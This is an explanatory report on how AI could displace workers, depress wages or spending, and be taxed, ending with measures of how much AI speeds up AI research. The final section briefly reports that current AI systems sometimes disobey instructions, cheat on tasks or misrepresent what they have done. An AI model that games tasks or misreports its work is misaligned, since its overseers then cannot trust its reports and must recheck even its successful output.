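New tasks have been a major source of jobs in the past. Tawil notes that six in ten jobs in 2018 were in professions that had emerged since 1940. But that took 78 years, and reinstatement, the demand for labour that new tasks create, seems to have weakened before the current AI boom. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987, displacement by automation reduced US demand for labour by 0.48 percent a year while reinstatement raised it by 0.47 percent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement grew to 0.70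 percent a year and reinstatement shrank to 0.35 percent. They infer both from changes in labour's share of each industry's income, so a change in employers' power to hold down wages could distort the figures. Still, the estimated net loss of demand for labour was larger in industries that adopted more robots, as their model would predict.

### When lower prices save jobs

The productivity effect depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI halves the labour needed to translate a page. An agency will keep all its translators only if customers order twice as many pages. Economists measure this response by the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

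If wages are the agency's only cost and competition makes it pass on the whole saving, the price halves. With an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same amount, so they buy twice as many pages and employment holds steady. Employment falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. If wages are only half of the agency's costs, the price falls by a quarter, and the elasticity has to be about 2.4 for employment to hold steady.

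| Price elasticity | Wages are the only cost | Wages are half of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 58 |
| 1 | 100 | 67 |
| 2 | 200 | 89 |
| 3 | 400 | 119 |

*Translators employed after AI halves the labour per page, starting from 100 and ignoring the cost of the AI*

Demand for some services barely responds to price. For example, people don't file more tax returns when accountants charge less. But their clients save money, and if they spend it in restaurants, restaurants will hire, although laid-off accountants will eat out less.

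Jobs moved between industries when American farms mechanised. Labour's share of farm income fell from 33 to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo. But manufacturing and other industry grew, and labour's share there was higher, at 47 percent in 1850 and 55 percent by 1890. Total demand for labour increased. However, the people who lose work are not always the ones who benefit. Tawil cites hand-weavers, whose wages and employment fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread.

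### AI as a rival applicant

Even when firms expand, AI may fill the new positions. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. It has 300 people and 25 firms, which start with eight positions each. Firms add a position when they expect it to pay for itself, and they hire the cheapest applicant who can do the job. They also replace a person with AI if the savings over 12 periods exceed the cost of dismissal. In the main version, AI costs 70 percent of a human wage.

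| Price elasticity | Positions without AI | Positions with AI | Extra unemployment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 245 | 291 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 250 | 312 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 263 | 349 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 277 | 367 | 0.3 |

*Averages of 30 simulated runs*

AI ends up with about a third of the jobs at every elasticity of demand. When demand is elastic, firms grow enough to employ nearly as many people as before; otherwise, AI fills jobs that people would have had.

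Unemployment rises even at an elasticity of 1.5, because AI applicants have an advantage in the job search. People take time to find suitable openings and make roughly one application per period, while an AI system reads every advertisement at once and applies to five firms. If a firm rejects it, another AI applicant takes its place. In the main version, 94 percent of dismissed workers eventually found work again, but until then they competed for openings that often went to AI.

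In the simulation, unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points when AI is cheap but by 9.2 when it costs as much as a person, even though firms then dismiss nobody. Cheap AI encourages firms to expand, whereas expensive AI fills existing openings without creating as many new ones, much like a so-so technology.

Fofanah chose simplified parameters to show a mechanism and says that they "put no numbers on real markets", so these figures are not forecasts. Wages in the simulation cannot fall, which removes one of the main ways unemployed people get hired. The simulated supply of AI applicants is also practically unlimited, which makes it much easier for AI to win so many jobs at the same price as people.

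### If AI can do every task

Reinstatement helps workers only if people do the new tasks better or more cheaply than machines. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, consider what happens if that stops being true. They break work into elementary tasks, such as recalling a theory or recognising an expression on a student's face. On this view, a new job combines elementary tasks that already exist. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request and judging the answer, all of which people did long before chatbots. An AI system that could do every elementary task could therefore also do every new job.

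Elementary tasks in this model differ in how much computing power they need, and machines can do more of them each year. Wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. Output needs both machines and people, so investing in more machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But automation crowds people into fewer tasks. If it gets too far ahead of investment, labour stops being scarce, and a worker earns only what it would cost to use a machine for the same work.

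| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising, with output growing about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, while others stay out of reach | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

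*Korinek and Suh's four scenarios*

With the model's parameters, a collapse cuts wages to a little over a third of their starting level. Output meanwhile grows much faster than before, eventually by 18 percent a year in the baseline scenario.

A common reply is that tasks left to people become bottlenecks and gain value. If AI drafts a thousand contracts a day and a lawyer has to approve each one, each hour of the lawyer's time becomes more valuable. Korinek and Suh's model includes this effect, which is why wages can rise at first, but the gain lasts only while enough such tasks remain. In one of their examples, with plentiful capital, total wages climb until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and then fall by about 85 percent. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers were safe from a later fall in wages.

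Restrepo (2025), Acemoglu's co-author on the task model, is more hopeful about wages. *We Won't be Missed* points out that AI able to do any job would still need computing power, which has other uses. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work took $40 of computing power, a hospital would save money by employing a nurse for less than $40 an hour. In the long run, workers' wages cannot exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them.

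Restrepo expects AI to take on all "bottleneck" work, meaning work the economy needs in order to keep growing, such as producing energy. People might keep some "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or live performance, but their wages would face the same ceiling, because firms would automate the work if wages rose above it.

Total wages in Restrepo's model end up at least as high as before AI. He argues that a group of people could always set up a community without AI and produce what they used to, so the AI economy must pay them at least that much. Labour's share of income still falls towards zero, because computing power keeps growing while the number of workers does not. If wages rose from 60 to 90 while output rose from 100 to 9,000, workers would earn 50 percent more, but their share would drop from 60 percent to 1 percent. Nearly all the rest would go to the owners of computing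 power.

The two models differ on wages largely because workers in Korinek and Suh's model also rely on other capital. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if the community needs scarce resources that the AI economy also uses. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the return on capital roughly triples when wages collapse, so the community would pay about three times as much to use its machines. Restrepo answers that AI would also help expand the supply of resources like energy and land. That may be true eventually, but real workplaces need buildings, equipment and electricity, so his guarantee for wages looks weak during a rapid transition.

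A society could also decide to keep some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests and judges as examples. With enough such jobs, wages could continue to grow even after machines can do everything.

### Why speed matters

Losing a job hurts workers even when other work exists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost or left jobs they had held for at least three years because their workplace closed or moved, they had too little work, or their employer abolished their position or shift. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again, while 17.0 percent of the men and 14.3 percent of the women had left the labour force.

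Workers displaced by technology seem to fare worse than other displaced workers. A Goldman Sachs study, reported by Fortune (2026), tracked more than 20,000 Americans using four decades of data. Over the ten years after losing a job, the real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. They also took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find work. Many moved into more routine jobs because the technology had also reduced the value of their skills elsewhere. The researchers identified these workers by occupation, so the comparison does not prove that technology caused each job loss.

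Some workers can change jobs more easily than others. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* places 26.5 million of the 37.1 million Americans in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI in occupations whose workers have an above-average ability to change jobs. That leaves more than 10 million without that advantage. After the 2008–2009 recession, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work than those aged 35 to 44, according to research cited by Brookings. Retraining helps, but Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that it raised earnings less for people who moved into occupations highly exposed to AI.

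Slow change gives people more ways to avoid these losses. If an occupation shrinks by 3 percent a year, retirement may account for most of the decline, and young people can choose other work. If the same jobs disappear in four years, many people lose them mid-career and look for work at the same time.

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, built a model to isolate the effect of speed. In the main version, AI eventually automates 35 percent of work, and adoption takes either 14.6 or 4.4 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level. Retraining and job placement can return at most about 2.6 percent of the workforce to work each year. Displacement peaks at that rate on the slow path but at almost 9 percent on the fast path, where a long queue forms for retraining and job placement. Workers who get through the queue enter their new occupations at the same time, which pushes down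 wages there. Others give up and live on disability benefits or retire early.

On the slow path, 8 percent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26 percent on the fast path. Both paths displace a little under a third of the workforce, so these shares equal about 2.5 percent and about 8 percent of all workers.

Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that AI would have to raise labour productivity by at least 7.2 percent in total for these benefits to outweigh the extra losses to workers, even after counting the value of free time to those who stop working. He compares this with estimates of 9.4 and 4.1 percent from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and only the higher one meets the threshold.

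Levy Yeyati based the model's 8 percent starting figure on survey data, but the jump to 26 percent is a calculation. Nobody knows how many people a country could retrain in a year. With half the retraining capacity the model assumes, the share who leave for good is 24 percent on the slow path and 45 percent on the fast one. The productivity gain needed to justify the fast path also falls from 7.2 to 3.8 percent if AI eventually automates 25 percent of work instead of 35 percent.

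In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can also collapse if investment falls behind automation, even if there are always some tasks that only people can do. Their formulas and parameters imply that faster automation raises long-run wage growth until 9 percent of the remaining tasks are automated each year. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 percent, investment cannot keep pace and wages collapse. The thresholds would shift with other parameters, but they show how the speed of automation could determine whether the same technology raises or lowers wages.

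Firms have little reason to consider how displacing a worker affects others who are looking for work. In Levy Yeyati's model, one extra displaced worker at the peak of the slow path lengthens the queue for everyone else, at a cost to the others of about 1.3 years of average earnings. Five years later, when the queue is shorter, the cost would be less than half a year's earnings. A firm that waited until then would spare others much of that cost, but it would give up five years of savings for no gain.

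## Can layoffs spread by reducing consumer spending?

When a firm replaces staff with AI, the workers who lose their jobs spend less at other businesses. If the lost sales led those businesses to cut staff too, layoffs could spread even to firms that have no use for AI.

### Citrini Research's scenario

In February 2026 Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, which imagines how layoffs could spread by reducing consumer spending. It takes the form of a memo written in June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its peak. Citrini invented the events and figures, and called the memo "a scenario, not a prediction".

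The scenario begins in software. ServiceNow charges per user, so when its customers cut 15 percent of their staff, they cancel 15 percent of their licences. ServiceNow then cuts its own staff and spends the savings on AI, and other employers do the same. In one example, a company cuts its spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its total costs have fallen even though its AI budget has quadrupled, so it has no reason to stop when sales are weak.

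Citrini describes a scenario in which layoffs and falling spending form a loop "with no natural brake". Most of the people who lose their jobs are well paid, so the loss of spending is large. Citrini says the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending. In the scenario, a product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, competing with existing drivers. Laid-off workers draw on their savings, so the damage doesn't show for two or three quarters. Then software companies default on their loans, and lenders begin to worry about mortgages held by borrowers with excellent credit.

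### Prices, profits and debt

The economist Paul Krugman writes in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that the essay may have contributed to an 800-point fall in the Dow Jones share index, and compares the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. He agrees that people hurt by AI will spend less, but argues that if AI makes firms much more productive, prices will fall and everyone else will be able to buy more. Streaming destroyed the video rental business within a few years, but Krugman cannot think of a case where such disruption caused a general economic crisis.

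Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, makes the same point about the missing brake: "It's called prices." He also objects to what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy, because GDP is the sum of several kinds of spending and cannot grow while all of them shrink. This seems right, since every dollar of output is income for someone, even if it goes to the owner of a data centre. But the spiral does not depend on Ghost GDP. In the scenario, firms spend more on AI while consumers cut back, and GDP is falling by mid-2027.

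Whether layoffs reduce total spending depends partly on what happens to the money firms save. The insurer described earlier saves $40,000 a year by replacing a clerk with AI. If it lowers its premiums, its customers can spend the $40,000 elsewhere. If it pays the money to shareholders who save most of it, total spending falls unless someone else borrows those savings and spends them. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can encourage borrowing by cutting interest rates. Citrini argues that lower rates would ease the financial crisis but would not make human work valuable again. That is true of the jobs AI has taken, but lower rates could still protect jobs in restaurants and shops.

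Krugman allows for one exception. AI could cause a recession if the people and firms that lose from it were so deeply in debt that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He sees no evidence of this. Citrini's scenario depends on such heavy debt, because the worst damage comes through $13 trillion of mortgages and through loans to software companies. Falling prices would not help much, since a mortgage payment stays the same when the borrower's pay falls. Interest rate cuts can also be slow to work after a debt crisis. The Federal Reserve cut rates almost to zero in December 2008, yet unemployment still rose to 10 percent in October 2009 and took about six more years to fall to 5 percent.

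### The AI Layoff Trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, asked why firms that could see the loss of customers coming would not hold back. In their model, N identical firms sell to the same customers. People do all the work at first, and each firm chooses what share of its tasks, α (alpha), to automate. A task costs w in wages or c with AI, so automating it saves:

s = w − c

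Displaced workers recover a share η (eta) of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a share λ (lambda) of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and fitting AI to the next one costs kα, which rises as they go on. Because the firms share the industry's sales equally, a firm that automates one more task loses only ℓ/N in sales. It stops when the saving no longer covers that loss and the cost of fitting AI to the task:

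s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

If the firms decided together and wanted the highest joint profit, they would count the whole loss:

α = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

The difference comes from a *demand externality*, the sales that other firms lose when one firm's layoffs reduce workers' spending. "Every firm feels a tiny pinch," Tsoukalas said in a statement quoted in HCAMag's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?*

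Suppose AI costs 30 percent of a wage, displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay, workers spend half their income in the industry, and k is 1. With wages set at 1, s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35.

| | Tasks automated | Rise in profit | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Highest joint profit | 35% | 6.1 | 76 |
| Two firms | 52.5% | 4.6 | 63 |
| Ten firms | 66.5% | 1.2 | 53 |
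| Very many firms | 70% | 0 | 51 |

*Profit and workers' income per 100 of original wages*

When there are very many firms, competition leaves owners earning no more than they would have without AI, while workers lose almost half their income.

Owners end up worse off than before AI only if AI saves the industry less than the industry loses in sales. Suppose AI cost 70 percent of a wage and had no integration costs. Each firm would still automate everything, because it would face the same prisoner's dilemma that kept both bakeries open on Sundays, and profits would fall by 5 for every 100 originally paid in wages.

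However, layoffs do not spread in this model. A firm's best choice does not depend on what its rivals do, so each of the ten firms automates 66.5 percent of its tasks whether the others automate everything or nothing. Falling sales hurt the firms but do not cause further layoffs. The model is a reason to expect too much automation, which is a different problem from Citrini's spiral.

### How much depends on the assumptions

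In the main version of the model, each firm produces the same amount however much it automates, so when customers have less to spend, the price falls until everything sells. Buyers therefore save what the firms lose in revenue, but the joint optimum leaves out this saving because it includes only profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar omission when they consider AI that produces more per task than a person. They find that such AI widens the gap between actual and ideal automation, because each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals, but they add that their measure understates buyers' gains from lower prices.

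Because of this omission, the model's formula implies that a planner who gave workers' income half as much weight as profits would allow no automation at all in the example above. Few people would accept that conclusion about a technology that cuts the cost of a task by 70 percent, so the model's ideal rate of automation seems too low.

The main version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that relaxing this assumption changes the result little. If owners spent half of their profits there, ten firms would automate 63.6 percent of their tasks instead of 66.5 percent. Automating beyond the joint optimum of 35 percent lowers total profit, so owners also have less to spend.

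Falling wages help more because they make workers cheaper compared with AI. If wages fell by a fifth, ten firms would automate about 47 percent of their tasks. That would still be 25 percentage points above the joint optimum at the lower wage, and everyone who kept a job would earn less.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas keep the assumption of a single industry. They argue that a model with several industries would show a bigger problem, because layoffs in one would reduce sales in all of them. But profits spent in other industries create sales there, whereas in the model that money disappears. Some of today's AI spending, for example, goes to electricians who build data centres. Profits spent or invested elsewhere can therefore restore total demand, though often for different firms and workers. The model also has no central bank to respond if total spending falls.

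Automation can reduce consumption in the long run even when prices are flexible and people invest. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models a whole economy in which prices adjust, households save and every market clears. In this model, long-run consumption can fall if automation makes it harder for low-skilled workers to move up, if few households own a share of the gains, and if existing equipment becomes obsolete quickly. Consumption rises if productivity gains are larger and ownership is wider.

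Based on a rough comparison with US data, Bayraktar places the country near the boundary between the two outcomes. The pessimistic case is a stress test with harsh assumptions, including that equipment and buildings lose value about three times as fast as before. But it shows that households could lose even if central banks kept demand steady.

### How layoffs could spread

In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) found conditions under which one firm's layoffs make layoffs at other firms more likely. The title refers to an older theory that factories in a poor country can succeed if many open at once, because each factory's workers buy what the others make. In Banerjee and Wang's model, firms sell services in one region and buy AI from a supplier outside it. Each firm can keep a full team of specialists who work with AI, or replace part of the team with AI. Clients pay more for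 the full team's work, but the team's salaries stay the same when business is slow, whereas AI fees fall when there is less work.

Suppose an architecture practice pays its team $300,000 a year and could save $100,000 by replacing a third of it with AI. After paying for AI, but before paying salaries, it keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales with the full team and 70 cents with the smaller one. Keeping the full team is therefore more profitable only if sales exceed $500,000. When other local firms keep their teams, the practice sells $530,000 of work. When they automate, local people have less to spend and its sales fall to $470,000, so it makes more money by cutting its team too.

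| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the team | $177,000 | $123,000 |
| Automate | $171,000 | $129,000 |

*The practice's yearly profit, with invented figures*

Unlike the bakeries, the practice does best by doing what the others do. If every firm keeps its team, none wants to automate. Once every firm has automated, none can afford to rebuild its team alone, although all of them would earn $48,000 more if they rebuilt together. The outcome can depend on expectations, because firms that expect sales to shrink will automate, and their layoffs then shrink sales.

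The problem remains even if the firms are locally owned, because AI fees still leave the region. In the US as a whole, much of that money stays in the country, and the central bank can respond to a fall in spending. The model therefore shows what could happen to a city better than what could happen to the national economy. It also assumes that a human team is more profitable when business is good. If AI were cheaper and clients liked its work just as much, firms would automate regardless of what nearby firms did.

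Meng and Chen, whose study of employment data is described above, modelled the wider spiral in an earlier version of that paper in March 2026. In their model, new jobs for people partly offset displacement. They presented that version as a stress test and replaced it with the employment study in November.

Neither kind of demand problem has appeared in the national figures yet. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the sign to look for is falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and that displacement has not reached the necessary scale. They describe their result as a vulnerability, not a current crisis.

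### What the trap implies for policy

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compared six policies and concluded that only a tax on automation would fully correct the problem. The table applies their formulas to the example with ten firms.

| Policy | Tasks automated | Highest joint profit at | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 |
| Basic income | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 |
| Tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 |
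| Workers receive all profits | 63.6% | 35% | 28.6 |
| Five of the ten firms agree to hold back | 59.5% | 35% | 24.5 |
| Retraining raises recovered pay to 65% | 68.3% | 52.5% | 15.8 |
| Tax of 31.5% of the wage per automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A basic income gives everyone the same amount, so a person who loses a job still loses the whole wage, and the firm still saves it. Forward Future's *Economists just proved UBI can't stop AI layoffs* accepts that the trap exists but says the finding on basic income is wrong because it rests on "a flawed assumption". The finding is narrower than it sounds. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that it does not cover every form of basic income, and they expect the payments to protect living standards. Money that goes only to displaced workers, such as wage insurance or severance pay, does reduce ℓ in their model because it replaces lost spending.

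A tax on profits would not discourage layoffs, because the choice that earns a firm the most before a 30 percent tax still earns it the most afterward. Giving workers shares would return some profit to them as customers, but no firm would do this voluntarily, since it would pay the full cost and receive only a fraction of the extra sales.

The firms could agree to automate less, but each would earn more by breaking the agreement, and rivals cannot easily see how much of a company's work AI does. Unions and employers cannot fully solve the problem either, because most of the lost sales fall on other firms, which take no part in their negotiations.

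Retraining narrows the gap mainly by making more automation worthwhile. If displaced workers recovered all their pay, the gap would close without a tax, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt this will happen because displaced workers have usually suffered large, lasting losses. Their claim that only a tax can work therefore depends on evidence about past job losses as well as on the model. They suggest spending the revenue on retraining, which would allow the tax to fall over time. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy.

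The remedy also changes if Banerjee and Wang are right about how firms affect each other. Firms that had automated would pay firms that kept their workers, at no cost to the government, and the payments would end once every firm had all its workers back. Banerjee and Wang compare these payments to California's rules for electric cars, under which carmakers that sell too few electric cars buy credits from those that sell more.

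### Taxing automation in practice

The tax in the example would be $15,750 a year for a job that pays $50,000. To collect it, officials would have to know which tasks AI had taken over. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some scholars consider such taxes hard to define, administer and justify. *Position* (2026), which supports taxing AI use, rates an automation levy as hard to audit. A levy on layoffs would be easier to check, but it would miss jobs that firms leave unfilled, which seem to account for most displacement so far.

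Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a tax authority can demand payroll records and records of AI purchases. Those records would show that a hospital had bought an AI system and employed fewer clerks, but not whether one had caused the other. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also warn that a tax in one country could push automation abroad, and suggest border charges like those some governments use for carbon emissions.

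Timing is another difficulty. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites work by the economist Thümmel that supports subsidising automation while it is new and taxing it later, as machines get cheaper and inequality grows. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, which could happen soon, according to the paper. Governments could begin by removing existing tax advantages for using machines instead of people. South Korea's so-called robot tax did something similar by reducing a tax credit for investment in automation.

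Most American proposals in 2026 would tax the use of AI instead of the displacement of workers. AI companies charge by the *token*, a piece of text about as long as a short word. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge on each token, and Mallory McMorrow, while running for the Senate in Michigan, proposed a "Token Tax" to pay for a workforce fund. Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo suggested a 10 percent surcharge, with the money reserved for displaced workers. Amodei raised the idea of a 3 percent levy on revenue from AI use. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued for a tax on data centres' energy use.

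These taxes would be much easier to collect, but they would also fall on people who use AI without replacing a worker, such as a nurse who uses it to write up notes. They are far too small to do what Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want. In the example, the tax they propose slightly exceeds the whole cost of the AI. If a 10 percent surcharge raised that cost by the full 10 percent, ten firms would automate 63.5 percent of their tasks instead of 66.5 percent.

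The proposals make more sense as a way to raise money for people who lose their jobs. Citrini points out that the US government relies heavily on taxes on pay, so mass job loss would reduce its revenue just as more people needed help. A tax on AI would bring in more as firms replaced more workers. At present, however, a small levy would support relatively few people. A 3% levy on Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised about $510 million. Four quarters at that level would be enough to pay about 40,000 people $50,000 each.

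## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

The faster AI improves, the less time workers and regulators have to adjust. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of their research AI now does. Such figures can measure the share of code that AI writes, the output of each engineer, the productivity of research, or the pace at which models improve. A large rise in AI-written code may barely change the pace of progress, but people often quote one of these measures as if it were another.

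### From AI-written code to better models

A researcher who works 40 hours a week might spend 10 of them writing code and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and working out what the results mean. If an AI system writes 90 percent of her code and cuts her coding time from 10 hours to 2, a week's work takes 32 hours, so she gets 1.25 times as much research done. Her output of code could triple, because code now takes so little effort that she asks for charts and test scripts she would never have bothered to write.

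AI speeds up the improvement of models less than it speeds up research work, because progress also depends on chips. Suppose the computing power for experiments stays the same, and the rate of software improvement is proportional to the square root of the research work. Then 25 percent more research work makes software improve about 12 percent faster. If better software accounts for half of the improvement in models and bigger training runs for the other half, the models improve only about 6 percent faster.

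| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 0% | 90% |
| Lines of code per week | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Research done per week | 1 | 1.25 |
| Pace at which models improve | 1 | 1.06 |

*Invented figures*

Her week is an example of *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer design. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

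Suppose AI makes 80 percent of a 100-hour project ten times faster. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 hours and runs about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80 percent instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, which is only five times faster. Halving the other 20 hours instead would help more, cutting the total from 28 hours to 18.

### Anthropic's figures

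Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase rose from a few percent before February 2025 to above 80 percent by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic counts the lines it can trace to Claude and considers the result conservative, because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

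In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. People also cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts. Claude now checks every change as well. Anthropic estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website.

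Researchers disagree about how much more productive engineers are when they produce eight times as much code. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, thinks researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive, though he was speaking only for himself. He reasons that if engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every project needed a fixed mix of the two, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work would take as long as before. An eightfold rise therefore means that the mix has changed. But the mix could also change because engineers produce a lot of code that matters little, like the charts in the example. For that reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code.

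Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it does not represent a speedup in real training.

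METR ran a similar test on code with much less room for improvement. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made training about 33 times faster, and METR estimates that each further 1 percent took them roughly 16 hours. The Decoder reports that six AI models made only small contributions when they started from a version that people had already improved dozens of times. Companies have probably put similar effort into the code that trains their best models, so the speedrun may be a better guide than the 52-fold gain to how much AI can improve that code.

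AI's ability to decide what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's own step. It preferred the suggestion 51 percent of the time when it came from the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent when it came from Mythos Preview. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time.

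Claude did better than two human researchers on a research problem with a clear score. Anthropic had a team of Claude agents study how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The weak supervisor performed worse than a strong model trained on correct answers, and the score was the share of that gap the researchers or agents closed. The two humans closed about 23 percent in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

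In September Anthropic published a broader measure. The share of its AI research and development that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The measure uses a 0-to-5 scale from the research group Epoch AI, where 0 means no automation and 5 means AI does the work entirely alone. Claude had not reached 5 on any of the work Anthropic measured.

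The Chinese news article *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26 percent figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Using Claude to grade Claude is a weakness, though the rise from 1 to 26 percent is probably too large to be only a grading error. The figure also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes, since a task that used to take a researcher a day counts as automated even if Claude needs a day too.

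### OpenAI, Google and the tasks that AI still fails

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, they ran for less time than people worked. This measures running time rather than results, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as a full day. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices.

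OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. The company notes that its computing power grew a lot over the same period, so AI may not be the main cause. It expects overall progress to rise more slowly than measures like this one.

Agents at OpenAI still need a lot of help. In more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output. OpenAI defines the automated "research intern" it announced in September as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

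Google has disclosed less. Chan and colleagues quote its statement that AI helps with almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". The statement contains no numbers, and it would be true whether AI suggested one line of code or wrote the whole program.

The best models also fail at some research tasks. GPT-6 could not solve some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Chan and colleagues add that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. These faults take up more time than the failed tasks alone, because somebody also has to check the successful ones.

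### Why trials of AI's effect became harder to run

Company records cannot show how long the same work would have taken without AI. METR tried to measure this in early 2025 with a randomised trial. It recruited 16 experienced developers, collected 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

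Checking and correcting AI's work takes time, which may help explain the result. When METR (2025) had an agent do some of the same tasks alone, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested early 2025 tools on projects that the developers already knew very well. But it is still a good reason to be careful with people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

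METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools but reported in February that the data had become unreliable (METR, 2026). More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If these were the people AI helped most, their absence would make AI look less useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Some developers now ran several agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long each task took. METR believed AI was probably speeding developers up more than a year earlier, but could not measure by how much.

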